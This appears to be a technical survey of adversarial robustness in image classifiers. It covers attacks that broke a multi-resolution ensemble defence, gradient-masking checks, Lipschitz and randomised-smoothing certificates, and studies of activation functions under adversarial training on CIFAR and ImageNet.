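Without adversarial training, the defence had a reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures with 100 classes. Starting from a blank image and maximising the score for "cat" also produced an image with the features of a cat, a property that researchers associate with robust networks.

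In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the published code and looked for gradient masking. They plotted the loss around an image and found many sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they averaged over the random choices. They also ran the 2022 test on the original attack, using a network altered to have adversarial examples, and the attack passed only 60% of the time.

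They then built up a stronger attack in stages. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent at an L∞ limit of 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, built on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, averaging over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

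On CIFAR-10, the largest drop came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while building the attack. CrossMax takes most of each class's score from a single layer, and that layer can change between steps, so the gradient probably kept switching between layers. AutoAttack missed most of the adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. The images that look like their target class did not guarantee robustness either. Zhang and colleagues point out that robust networks tend to have gradients that produce such images, but a network can have these gradients without being robust.

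Their first version reported a much lower accuracy, near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains how Fort found the error behind that figure. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round kept its changes within 8/255 of the previous round's result instead of the original image. Fort measured total changes of 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and the total could reach 160/255, which anyone would see. The attackers acknowledged the mistake, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version. They now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

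Fort maintains that the defence keeps real robustness. He measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger model that reads 54 layers, but calls the figure preliminary. His note omits the number of attack steps and the number of gradients averaged, both of which made a large difference in the table. Zhang and colleagues tested only 100 images, which leaves an uncertainty of about three percentage points. Their 13.8% and Fort's 20% are both far below 48%, and they do not contradict each other because each is an upper bound for a different model.

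Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count against the defence, because the perturbation changed what people saw. He showed a lecture audience altered images of a house and the sea with a short list of possible labels, and most people chose "road" and "mountain", as the network had. This is weak evidence, because it involved only two images and a restricted choice of labels. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the perturbations in their own adversarial examples resembled the new class and others did not.

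### Warning signs, and the bounded ReLU

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that suggest gradient masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.
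- Raising the perturbation limit does not raise the success rate.

A properly working attack should never produce any of these signs. Thermometer encoding, for example, kept 80% accuracy under its proposers' white-box attack but only 67% on examples transferred from another network. Finding none of the signs is less conclusive than finding one. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers have come to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some defences that inject random noise mask their gradients without showing any of the listed signs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

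In the bounded-ReLU experiments, FGSM failed on many images of the defended MNIST network even when its step could grow until the label changed, which is one sign of a hidden gradient. But FGSM also failed on about half the images of the undefended network, whose ordinary ReLUs aren't designed to hide a gradient, so the more likely cause is that FGSM takes a single step in a fixed direction. The second sign is absent, because FGSM examples built on the plain capped network harmed it more than examples transferred from the other networks, as expected when the gradient isn't hidden.

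The attacks differ mainly in what the attackers had to change. Brendel and Bethge had to rescale the units, and Tramèr and colleagues had to average over thousands of perturbations. Carlini and Wagner's existing attack worked unmodified against the combined defence, so the gradients must already have been usable. That fits the design, because nothing in the bounded-ReLU defence pushes totals above the cap, whereas Nayebi and Ganguli's penalty is meant to drive units into their flat ranges.

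Gradient masking may therefore explain why FGSM did so badly against the combined defence, but it can explain the 20% to 26% increase in distance that remained under the stronger attack only if that attack also missed closer adversarial examples. An adaptive attack could test whether it did, for instance by giving capped units a small slope above the cap during the backward pass. Carlini and Wagner did not need an adaptive attack to refute the original claim.

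## What limited slopes and noise can guarantee

The robustness figures for all the defences so far came from attacks, so a better attack could always lower them. A certificate avoids this weakness by proving that no perturbation shorter than a stated length, the certified radius, changes the network's answer for a given image. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes being able to prove robustness from being robust. A network may be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. A linear classifier allows an exact proof, but its decision boundary may be very close to the image.

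For ordinary ReLU networks, checking whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input is NP-complete, so exact checks are impractical for large networks. Researchers instead build classifiers whose robustness can be proved with little computation. One approach resembles the bounded ReLU but limits the slope of the whole network instead of the range of each unit. Another resembles noise training but also adds noise when the network classifies an image.

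### From a slope to a safe radius

Suppose that a network's logits have the Lipschitz constant L, measured in L2 distance:

‖Z(x + δ) − Z(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

Here the limit shrinks with the perturbation, unlike the constant bound that Zantedeschi and colleagues gave for capped units.

To change the label, an attacker has to close the margin M between the highest logit and the next one. He does this most efficiently by lowering the first and raising the second by the same amount a. The margin then shrinks by 2a, while the list of logits moves a distance of √(a² + a²) = √2·a. The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2 times the distance that the logits move, which is at most √2·L‖δ‖₂. As long as this is less than M, the label stays the same, so the certified radius is

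r = M / (√2 · L)

If M = 1 and L = 1, then r = 0.71. At that distance the logit vector can move by at most 0.71, which is just enough to produce a tie by lowering one logit by 0.5 and raising the other by 0.5.

Once L is known, computing the certificate takes little more than a single pass through the network to find the margin. The product of the layers' constants is always a valid L, but for AlexNet that product is 793,000, so a margin of 10 gives a radius of only 0.000009, less than 1/400 of a grey level in a single pixel.

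A larger margin alone doesn't help, since multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten. Brau and colleagues compare two networks around the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary residual network's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Layers that do not stretch

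Each layer's Lipschitz constant is at most ‖W‖, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. If ‖W‖ is at most 1 in every layer, the whole network's Lipschitz constant L is also at most 1.

Dividing each W by ‖W‖ keeps the proven L at 1 but may shrink signals that the network needs. A signal that halves in each of ten layers ends up 1,024 times smaller, and the margin shrinks with it. Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because they preserve the length of every vector, as a rotation does. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) describe them in *LipNeXt* as fundamental to networks of this kind.

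The earliest of these methods, Parseval networks, dates from 2017, the same year as the bounded-ReLU defence. Cisse and several co-authors added a penalty to the training loss that is zero only when W is orthogonal:

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix and the norm adds up the squares of all entries. If W is a single number w, one step of gradient descent on this penalty, with β and the step size both ½, replaces w by

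w · (1 + ½(1 − w²))

Starting from 0.5, successive steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. In a real network there is time for only a few such steps after each update, and the classification loss keeps pulling the weights away from orthogonality. The weights therefore end up only nearly orthogonal, which does not strictly limit L. Twenty layers with constants of 1.05 each allow an L of 2.65.

Later methods compute the weights from a matrix θ of unrestricted numbers, using a formula that can only produce suitable matrices. One such formula is W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. With two inputs and two outputs, W is a rotation, and training can change only its angle. Computing the formula at every training step used to make these networks slow. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of such layers, reports a slowdown of only about 10% compared with ordinary convolutions on ImageNet.

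Hu and colleagues keep the weights of their network, LipNeXt, orthogonal without using the formula. The weights start out orthogonal, and each training step multiplies them by a small rotation, which preserves orthogonality. Because the rotations are small, a few terms of a series approximate them well. Once per pass through the data, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, the network shifts a quarter of its channels one position up, down, left or right. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it also preserves length. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 85.0% to 62.2%.

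The activation function affects the margin in a way that Zantedeschi and colleagues did not consider. A ReLU is flat for negative totals, and each flat stretch uses less slope than the limit allows, which makes the margin smaller. A cap would add another flat stretch. LipNeXt avoids flat stretches by taking the absolute value in three quarters of its channels and leaving the others unchanged, so the slope is always 1 or −1. According to Brau and colleagues, though, residual networks with ReLUs and L = 1 can still in theory approximate any function with a single output and the same limit on its slope.

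Limiting the slope makes certificates possible without making them large. A network that trains with an ordinary loss may have a margin close to zero on most images, so the loss has to reward wide margins. The simplest version is

max(0, √2·L·r − M)

where M is the margin of the correct class. The loss disappears once the certified radius reaches the target r. For L = 1 and r = 0.14, the network needs a margin of 0.2, and for r = 1 it needs 1.41.

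The approach does not yet extend to every modern network. Attention, the central operation of transformers, multiplies parts of its input by each other, so its slope has no upper limit. Researchers have designed versions of attention with a limited slope, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### A vote over noisy copies

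Randomised smoothing puts no restriction on the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier f and define a new one, g, by majority vote. To classify an image x, g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies, lets f label each copy, and answers with the most frequent label. If f gives the leading label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the answer of g is the same for every perturbation shorter than

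R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, as in the flat-boundary formula of Ford and colleagues. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01,

R = 0.125 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 0.58

The proof for two classes starts from a fixed perturbation δ and considers every classifier that gives label A to 99% of the noisy copies of x. Among these, the one that gives A to the fewest noisy copies of x + δ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. That boundary lies 2.326σ from x, and the attacker moves straight towards it. After a perturbation of length ‖δ‖, the share of votes for A is

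Φ(2.326 − ‖δ‖/σ)

For σ = 0.25, A's share of the votes drops from 99% to 91% at a distance of 0.25, to 63% at 0.5 and to 50% at 0.58. The share falls more slowly for every other classifier with the same p_A, so A keeps its majority everywhere within 0.58, regardless of f's internal structure.

Earlier proofs gave smaller radii for the same vote. Cohen and colleagues show that their radius cannot be enlarged without knowing more about f, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same p_A and p_B would give a different answer. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, also rates this kind of worst-case analysis above earlier derivations based on privacy theory.

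The vote also limits a slope. However erratic f is, Φ⁻¹ of a label's share of the votes never changes by more than 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. The difference between two labels' values can therefore change by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing the initial difference by 2/σ gives the formula for R.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

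1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent label.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A that is too high with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above ½, report the label with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), using the bound for p_A. Otherwise abstain.

The last step sets p_B to 1 − p_A, its highest possible value. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.989, and the radius for σ = 0.25 is 0.57 instead of 0.58. The guarantee is probabilistic, with a chance of up to 0.1% per image that the stated radius is too large. That error rate allows about ten false certificates in 10,000 images.

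Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound on p_A stays slightly below 1, so the largest radius is about 3.8σ. For σ = 0.25 that is 0.95, and ten times as many copies would raise it only to about 1.09. In the 2019 experiments, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet.

Predicting a label without a radius needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds. The procedure abstains if the leading label's advantage could be due to chance. At α = 0.001, it returns a label for a vote of 70 to 30 but abstains at 60 to 40. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can look for a perturbation that makes the vote nearly even. The classifier then often abstains, even though the perturbation is inside the radius within which its label cannot change.

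### Noise training without the vote

Smoothing needs a network that classifies noisy images well, and an ordinary network is not trained on them. Cohen and colleagues therefore train theirs on images with Gaussian noise, much as Zantedeschi and colleagues had done. But Zantedeschi and colleagues then used the trained network directly, so the proof, which applies only to the vote, does not cover their defence.

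If 1% of an image's noisy copies are misclassified at σ = 0.25, the formula of Ford and colleagues also gives a distance of 0.58. This is an estimate of how far the image is from the network's own decision boundary, and it assumes that the boundary is flat. The answer from the vote over noisy copies, however, cannot change within 0.58 of the image, whatever the boundary's shape.

Without the vote, a tiny perturbation can still fool a network trained on noise. Suppose a network gives the wrong label throughout a ball of radius 1 whose edge lies 0.01 from a CIFAR-10 image. Noise of σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 13.9, so practically no noisy copy of the image lands in the ball. Noise training would therefore leave the wrong labels in place, and a perturbation only slightly longer than 0.01 would change the network's label. The vote would be unaffected, because hardly any of the voting copies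 land in the ball. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, call such regions "islands" and give the same explanation of why averaging removes their effect.

Adding a vote to the 2017 defence would need no retraining, but the noise levels used in training limit the radius it could certify. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest possible radius would be 0.19 on CIFAR-10, where σ was 0.05, and 1.14 on MNIST, where σ was 0.3. Without the vote, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a mean distance of 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and 2.58 on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 network would have to train with much more noise for a useful certificate.

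### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It counts only correct answers because a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is right. Unlike accuracy under attack, it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

Hu and colleagues report the best recent results for networks with a limited slope. The radii in these comparisons are multiples of 36/255, or about 0.14. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for LipNeXt and for BRONet, the strongest such network of 2025. "Extra images" means the training set included pictures from an image generator.

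| Network | Extra images | Clean | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (2025) | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet (2025) | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At the two larger radii, the generated images help much more than the new design. Without the generated images, making LipNeXt bigger improved clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. But more data will not close the gap quickly. Brau and colleagues cite measurements from 2025 in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

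The ImageNet results include the smoothed classifiers of 2019 for comparison:

| Classifier | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 86 million weights, extra images | 0.14 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights, trained for a larger radius | 1.0 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 67 | 49 |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 57 | 37 |
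| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 2.0 | 57 | 19 |
| Smoothing, σ = 1 | 3.0 | 44 | 12 |

Hu and colleagues claim improvements of 3% at the small radius and 8% at the large one. The 3% figure leaves out the version of BRONet trained with extra images, which has about a twentieth of LipNeXt's weights and comes within half a point of it. The 8% figure comes from a comparison with a network of 51 million weights that had a certified accuracy of 14.2%.

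At radius 1, the best slope-limited network of 2026 still has much lower clean and certified accuracy than the smoothed classifier of 2019. The gap is 15 points, far more than the uncertainty of about two points that comes from testing the smoothed classifier on only 500 images. But the slope-limited network needs one evaluation per image instead of 100,000, and its proof has no built-in error rate. Hu and colleagues argue that even a rate of 0.1% is unacceptable where security is critical.

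*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures for CIFAR-10, with 86.1% certified at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at a radius of 3. These radii are in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. An L1 perturbation of 3 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of only 0.05, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for L2 radii. The method also replaces most of the sampling with calculations on a linear approximation of the network. The resulting radius is an estimate unless the calculation also accounts for the approximation error.

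### The price in accuracy

Certifying a larger radius lowers accuracy on ordinary images. When Cohen and colleagues raised σ from 0.25 to 0.5 and then 1, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67% to 57% and then 44%. Slope-limited networks have the same trade-off. AOL, a 2022 design trained without extra images, certified 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.42, more than LipNeXt's 43.3%, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

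Part of the loss is unavoidable with a vote, because noise erases narrow regions whether or not they are correct. If the images of some class lie in a flat band 0.1 wide, and the noise has σ = 0.25, only about 16% of the noisy copies of an image in the middle of the band stay inside it, so the other class wins the vote even if f was right about every image. Lange and colleagues use a similar band to explain why an earlier method, which relabelled isolated points after comparing them with their noisy neighbours, works for a single flat boundary but not for more complicated classifiers.

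They ask whether an algorithm can learn an accurate classifier whose boundary is seldom close to the data. They measure this by the probability that a random data point lies within a distance r of the boundary, and they consider all classifiers for which this probability is at most K·r. Earlier algorithms could nearly match the accuracy of the best classifier in this group, but the classifiers they produced could be fragile. The new algorithm finds a classifier whose error rate is within ε of the best in the group, and it also keeps the probability that a point lies near the boundary proportional to K·r.

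Their construction combines a limit on slopes with Gaussian smoothing. The algorithm fits a polynomial Q(x, a), where the extra variable a stands for a distance, and penalises violations of

‖∇ₓQ(x, a)‖₂ ≤ ∂Q(x, a)/∂a

If Q never rises faster along x than along a, then moving the image by a distance r cannot raise Q(x, 0) above Q(x, r), or lower it below Q(x, −r). These two values therefore limit how much an attacker can change Q(x, 0), and the algorithm keeps them close together for most data points. Smoothing handles the places where the condition holds only approximately.

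This result shows what is possible in principle. It assumes that the data are normally distributed, which is not true of images, and the algorithm's running time grows at least as fast as d to the power of K²/ε², where d is the number of inputs. With K = 1, ε = 0.1 and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, that is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps, without counting the logarithmic factors in the exponent.

### Certificates that are wrong

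A guarantee about a network can be wrong if the program that computes it is inaccurate. Many programs estimate ‖W‖ by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W, which approaches the true value from below. If the program stops too early, L comes out too small and the radius too large. If the true constant were 2% above the estimate in each of 32 layers, the reported radius would be nearly twice the correct one.

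This problem has occurred in practice. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable errors in the published code of GloRo, a well-known method for certifying slope-limited networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, which trains in a number format with only two to three significant digits, so its guarantee depends on rounding throughout the computation.

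Other work calls radii "certified" without proving them. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks whose layers respond predictably to rotation and changes of scale have better certified bounds. The bounds come from CLEVER, which divides the margin by an estimate of the steepest slope near the image. If the true steepest slope exceeds the estimate, an adversarial example may lie inside the radius.

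### Perturbations outside the radius

The certified radii are small. A perturbation of length 0.42, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about two grey levels, and one of length 1.0 on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels changes each value by less than one. Certificates for L2 distance also guarantee little against other kinds of change. Turning a single colour pixel from black to white has an L2 length of 1.73, about four times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 table. The common L∞ limit of 8/255 allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10.

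More computation would not remove this restriction from smoothing. Cohen and colleagues prove that, when only the votes are known, Gaussian smoothing can guarantee an unchanged prediction for exactly those perturbations within an L2 distance of R. Guarantees suited to other distances need a different kind of noise or more knowledge of the network.

A certificate also does not guarantee the visible perturbations that Zantedeschi and colleagues wanted. It rules out adversarial changes below a certain length, but longer ones may still be hard to see. Tong and colleagues, for instance, allowed background changes with an L2 length of 20, far larger than any radius in the tables.

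A large enough radius could in principle rule out all perturbations that people overlook. In Redgrave and Czajka's study, viewers were still unlikely to notice changes of two grey levels. Changing every value in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph by two levels gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 3.0. The 2019 smoothed classifier certified 12% of ImageNet images at that radius.

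## Activation functions in adversarially trained networks, and how they are tested now

Adversarial training gives no certificates of robustness, but it produces the networks that keep the most accuracy under strong attacks. Most recent work on activation functions and robustness therefore uses adversarial training and compares which functions work best with it.

### The worst case in place of the average

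Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, set out the objective that Madry and several co-authors introduced in 2017:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ ∈ S} J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of permitted perturbations, for example all those that change no pixel value by more than ε. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation in S that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Noise training has the same outer minimisation but averages the loss over random perturbations, so a perturbation that the noise almost never produces has almost no effect on the weights.

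The earlier linear classifier with 784 weights and a margin of 3 shows how much the two objectives differ. Random changes of 0.05 per pixel leave its average cross-entropy at about 0.05, while the worst changes of the same size raise it to 1.26. Noise training would leave the weights almost unchanged, but adversarial training would strongly favour smaller ones because the worst perturbation lowers a linear classifier's margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁.

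A deep network has no such formula, so projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum. It starts from a random permitted perturbation and repeats the step

δ ← Π( δ + a · sign(∇J(θ, x + δ, y)) )

where a is the step size and Π moves δ back into the permitted set. With a limit of 8 grey levels and steps of 2, a pixel value already raised by 7 would go to 9, and Π returns it to 8. After about ten steps, the network trains on the result.

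The network learns to resist only the adversarial examples that this inner attack finds. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, trained one version of a network on examples from one-step FGSM and another on examples from seven-step PGD. Even under an FGSM attack, the PGD-trained version was more accurate, at 47.05% compared with 27.27% for the FGSM-trained version.

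Adversarial training also overfits: robust accuracy on the test images starts to fall partway through training while it keeps rising on the training images. Rebuffi and colleagues reduced this without a new activation function, by averaging the weights over many training steps and pasting parts of one training image into another. They reached 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255 without outside images, almost three points above the previous best.

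### Why smooth functions might help

In adversarial training the defender runs an attack at every step, and therefore needs good gradients. A ReLU gives poor ones near zero. A unit with a total of −0.01 has a slope of 0, and one with a total of 0.01 has a slope of 1, so a tiny change to the image can redirect the attack. Softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU, avoids the jump:

(1/α) ln(1 + e^(αx))

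With α = 28, its slopes at those two totals are 0.43 and 0.57. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie et al., 2020) argues for smooth functions and attributes their improvement over ReLU to better gradients while the adversarial examples are being made. Two other common smooth functions are Swish, also called SiLU, which is x/(1 + e^(−x)), and GELU, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal number falls below x.

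This reasoning conflicts with the reasoning behind the k-winners-take-all defence, which deliberately made gradients useless and so spoiled its own adversarial training. Smoothness also helps later attackers, so a good result with a smooth function is somewhat easier to believe.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced the test that most of this work now uses in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

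- AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- AutoPGD with a rescaled difference of logits, aimed at one wrong class at a time.
- FAB, which approximates the network as linear, much as DeepFool does, and looks for the nearest class boundary.
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error.

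In its untargeted form, the rescaled loss is

−(Z_y − max{Zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class leads with logits of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −0.5. For logits of 500, 300 and 100 it is still −0.5, so enlarging the logits, as defensive distillation does, no longer weakens the attack.

Before AutoAttack, defenders chose the step size, the number of steps and the loss themselves, and a poor choice made their defence look better. AutoAttack removes these choices, which also makes results from different papers comparable. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and, for all but one, measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

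AutoAttack remains a fixed attack that is not adapted to the defence being tested, and it greatly overestimated the robustness of the multi-resolution ensemble. Its safeguard against bad gradients is Square Attack, which normally makes 5,000 queries per image, whereas the attack that broke k-winners-take-all used two million. Testing a defence that makes random choices requires a special version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over many draws.

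### A cap with a rounded corner

The bounded activation function came back in 2025. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, proposed

f(x) = (1/α) ln(1 + e^(−αx)) + x

after clipping x to the range from −γ/α to γ/α. They present the function as new, but moving x inside the logarithm turns the formula into softplus, so only the clipping is different. They kept γ at about 66.7 and varied α. Their most robust network had α = 36, which stops the output at 66.7/36 ≈ 1.85. That is nearly a bounded ReLU with a cap of 1.85 and a slightly rounded corner at zero.

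Their argument for it rests on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. A lower value guarantees a smaller gap between performance on training and test data. They treat the clipping as a limit on how large a layer's output can be relative to its input. But the derivation needs a limit on how much the output changes when the input changes, and clipping doesn't lower that limit. Zantedeschi and colleagues' constant bound had much the same flaw. The new paper does derive a maximum slope below 1, but with γ = 66.7 it is only about 10⁻²⁹ below 1.

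Yu and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 and tested it with AutoAttack. Accuracy under attack was 51.96% with the new function, 49.82% with ReLU and 49.36% with GELU. The paper gives two figures for Swish, 47.45% in the text and 49.36% in a caption. Yu and colleagues also write in the introduction that GELU consistently beats ReLU in adversarial training, but GELU scored lower than ReLU in this test.

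Some of the two-point gain probably comes from selection. The figure for the new function is the highest of many single runs with α between 5 and 50, while each baseline is the best of three runs. If all 46 integer values of α were equally good and repeated runs had a standard deviation of half a point, the best of the 46 would still beat the best of three by about 0.7 points on average.

The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the cap, because raising α both lowers the cap and sharpens the corner. Yu and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack.

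### How sharply the function should bend

Three of the same researchers then studied the corner without the clipping. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, measure its sharpness by the function's largest second derivative, which is the fastest rate at which the slope changes. They use three related functions. Each one after the first is the derivative of the one before, multiplied by x:

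| Function | Largest second derivative |
|---|---|
| Softplus, (1/α) ln(1 + e^(αx)) | α/4 |
| Adjustable Swish, x/(1 + e^(−αx)) | α/2 |
| The next in the series | α |

They adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each function and each integer value of α from 1 to 50, then ran AutoAttack at 8/255. The three curves of robust accuracy differed when plotted against α, but nearly coincided when plotted against the largest second derivative, up to a value of 15. All three peaked where that derivative was between 4 and 10. The peak was in the same range for two other methods of adversarial training, a wider network, and CIFAR-100.

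A second derivative of 7 still means a fairly sharp corner. For softplus it requires α = 28, and the slope then rises from 10% to 90% of its full value while the total increases by 0.16. The comparison with standard functions, all with the same training, was as follows:

| Function | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23 | 51.37 |
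| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39 | 43.11 |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.88 | 51.69 |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.53 | 48.08 |
| Softplus, α = 28 | 7 | 86.65 | 54.57 |
| Adjustable Swish, α = 14 | 7 | 87.24 | 54.79 |

The two Swish rows are the most informative. They use the same formula, and changing α from 1 to 14 added 6.7 points. Softplus without clipping gained 3.2 points over ReLU, more than the clipped version gained in the 2025 paper. The training methods differ, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to think clipping contributed anything.

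Sharpness cannot be the whole explanation, though. ELU, which is exponential for negative totals, bends slightly more sharply than GELU but scored 8.6 points lower. GELU also did as well as ReLU, even though GELU's corner is very gentle and ReLU's is infinitely sharp.

The range from 4 to 10 depends on scale as well. Writing f_α for softplus,

f_α(cx)/c = f_{cα}(x)

so a network can sharpen a gentle function by enlarging the weights before it and shrinking those after it, just as it can undo a cap. The consistent peak suggests that training does not do this freely. But all the networks in the study were residual ones, and a design whose totals have a different typical size could have its peak elsewhere.

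Yu and colleagues explain the peak by the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. Earlier work had linked flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, to better performance on new data. For a network with one hidden layer and a squared loss, the second derivative of the loss with respect to a hidden unit's incoming weight is

(v σ′(z) x)² + (F − y) v σ″(z) x²

where x is the input to that weight, z the unit's total, σ the activation function, v the unit's outgoing weight, and F − y the network's error. Take x = 1, v = 0.5, an error of 0.2 and z = 0, where the slope is ½. The first term is 0.06. The second is 0.05 for ordinary Swish and 0.7 for a function with a second derivative of 7. Sharper functions therefore make the loss more curved where the error is large, as it often is in adversarial training.

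This explains a decline above the range, but it also implies that the gentlest corner should be best. The paper attributes the decline below 4 to a loss of expressive power, because a function that bends too gently is almost a straight line. Consistent with this, clean accuracy also fell below 4. The curvature of the loss was lowest between 4 and 10, but Yu and colleagues measured it on networks with ordinary training, so the evidence for the mechanism is indirect.

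The study used only AutoAttack and trained one network per setting. Smooth functions with non-zero slopes give little reason to suspect gradient masking, so an adaptive attack seems less urgent here than for a capped function, and repeated training runs would be more useful. With 10,000 test images, random variation in the choice of images alone makes each accuracy uncertain by about half a percentage point, which is more than the gap between GELU and ReLU.

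### A ranking that depends on the test

Dang and colleagues compared eleven activation functions and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that ReLU is usually the best choice. They trained a modified ResNet-18 on PGD examples and noisy images, with slightly softened labels. One of the functions, HardTanh, caps its output at −1 and 1. The table shows percentage accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 for some of the functions, with two ways of setting the learning rate:

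| Function | Fixed rate | Falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 67.96 | 50.67 |
| HardTanh | 58.54 | 47.55 |
| Softplus | 49.72 | 58.86 |
| CeLU | 42.02 | 57.64 |
| GELU | 38.25 | 37.54 |

Changing the learning rate moved ReLU from well ahead of softplus to eight points behind it. The paper also reports ReLU results from another experiment with what appears to be the same set-up, and the two sets of results differ by 2.6 points for the fixed rate and 5.3 for the falling one. Most of the ranking could therefore reflect how well the training happened to suit each function.

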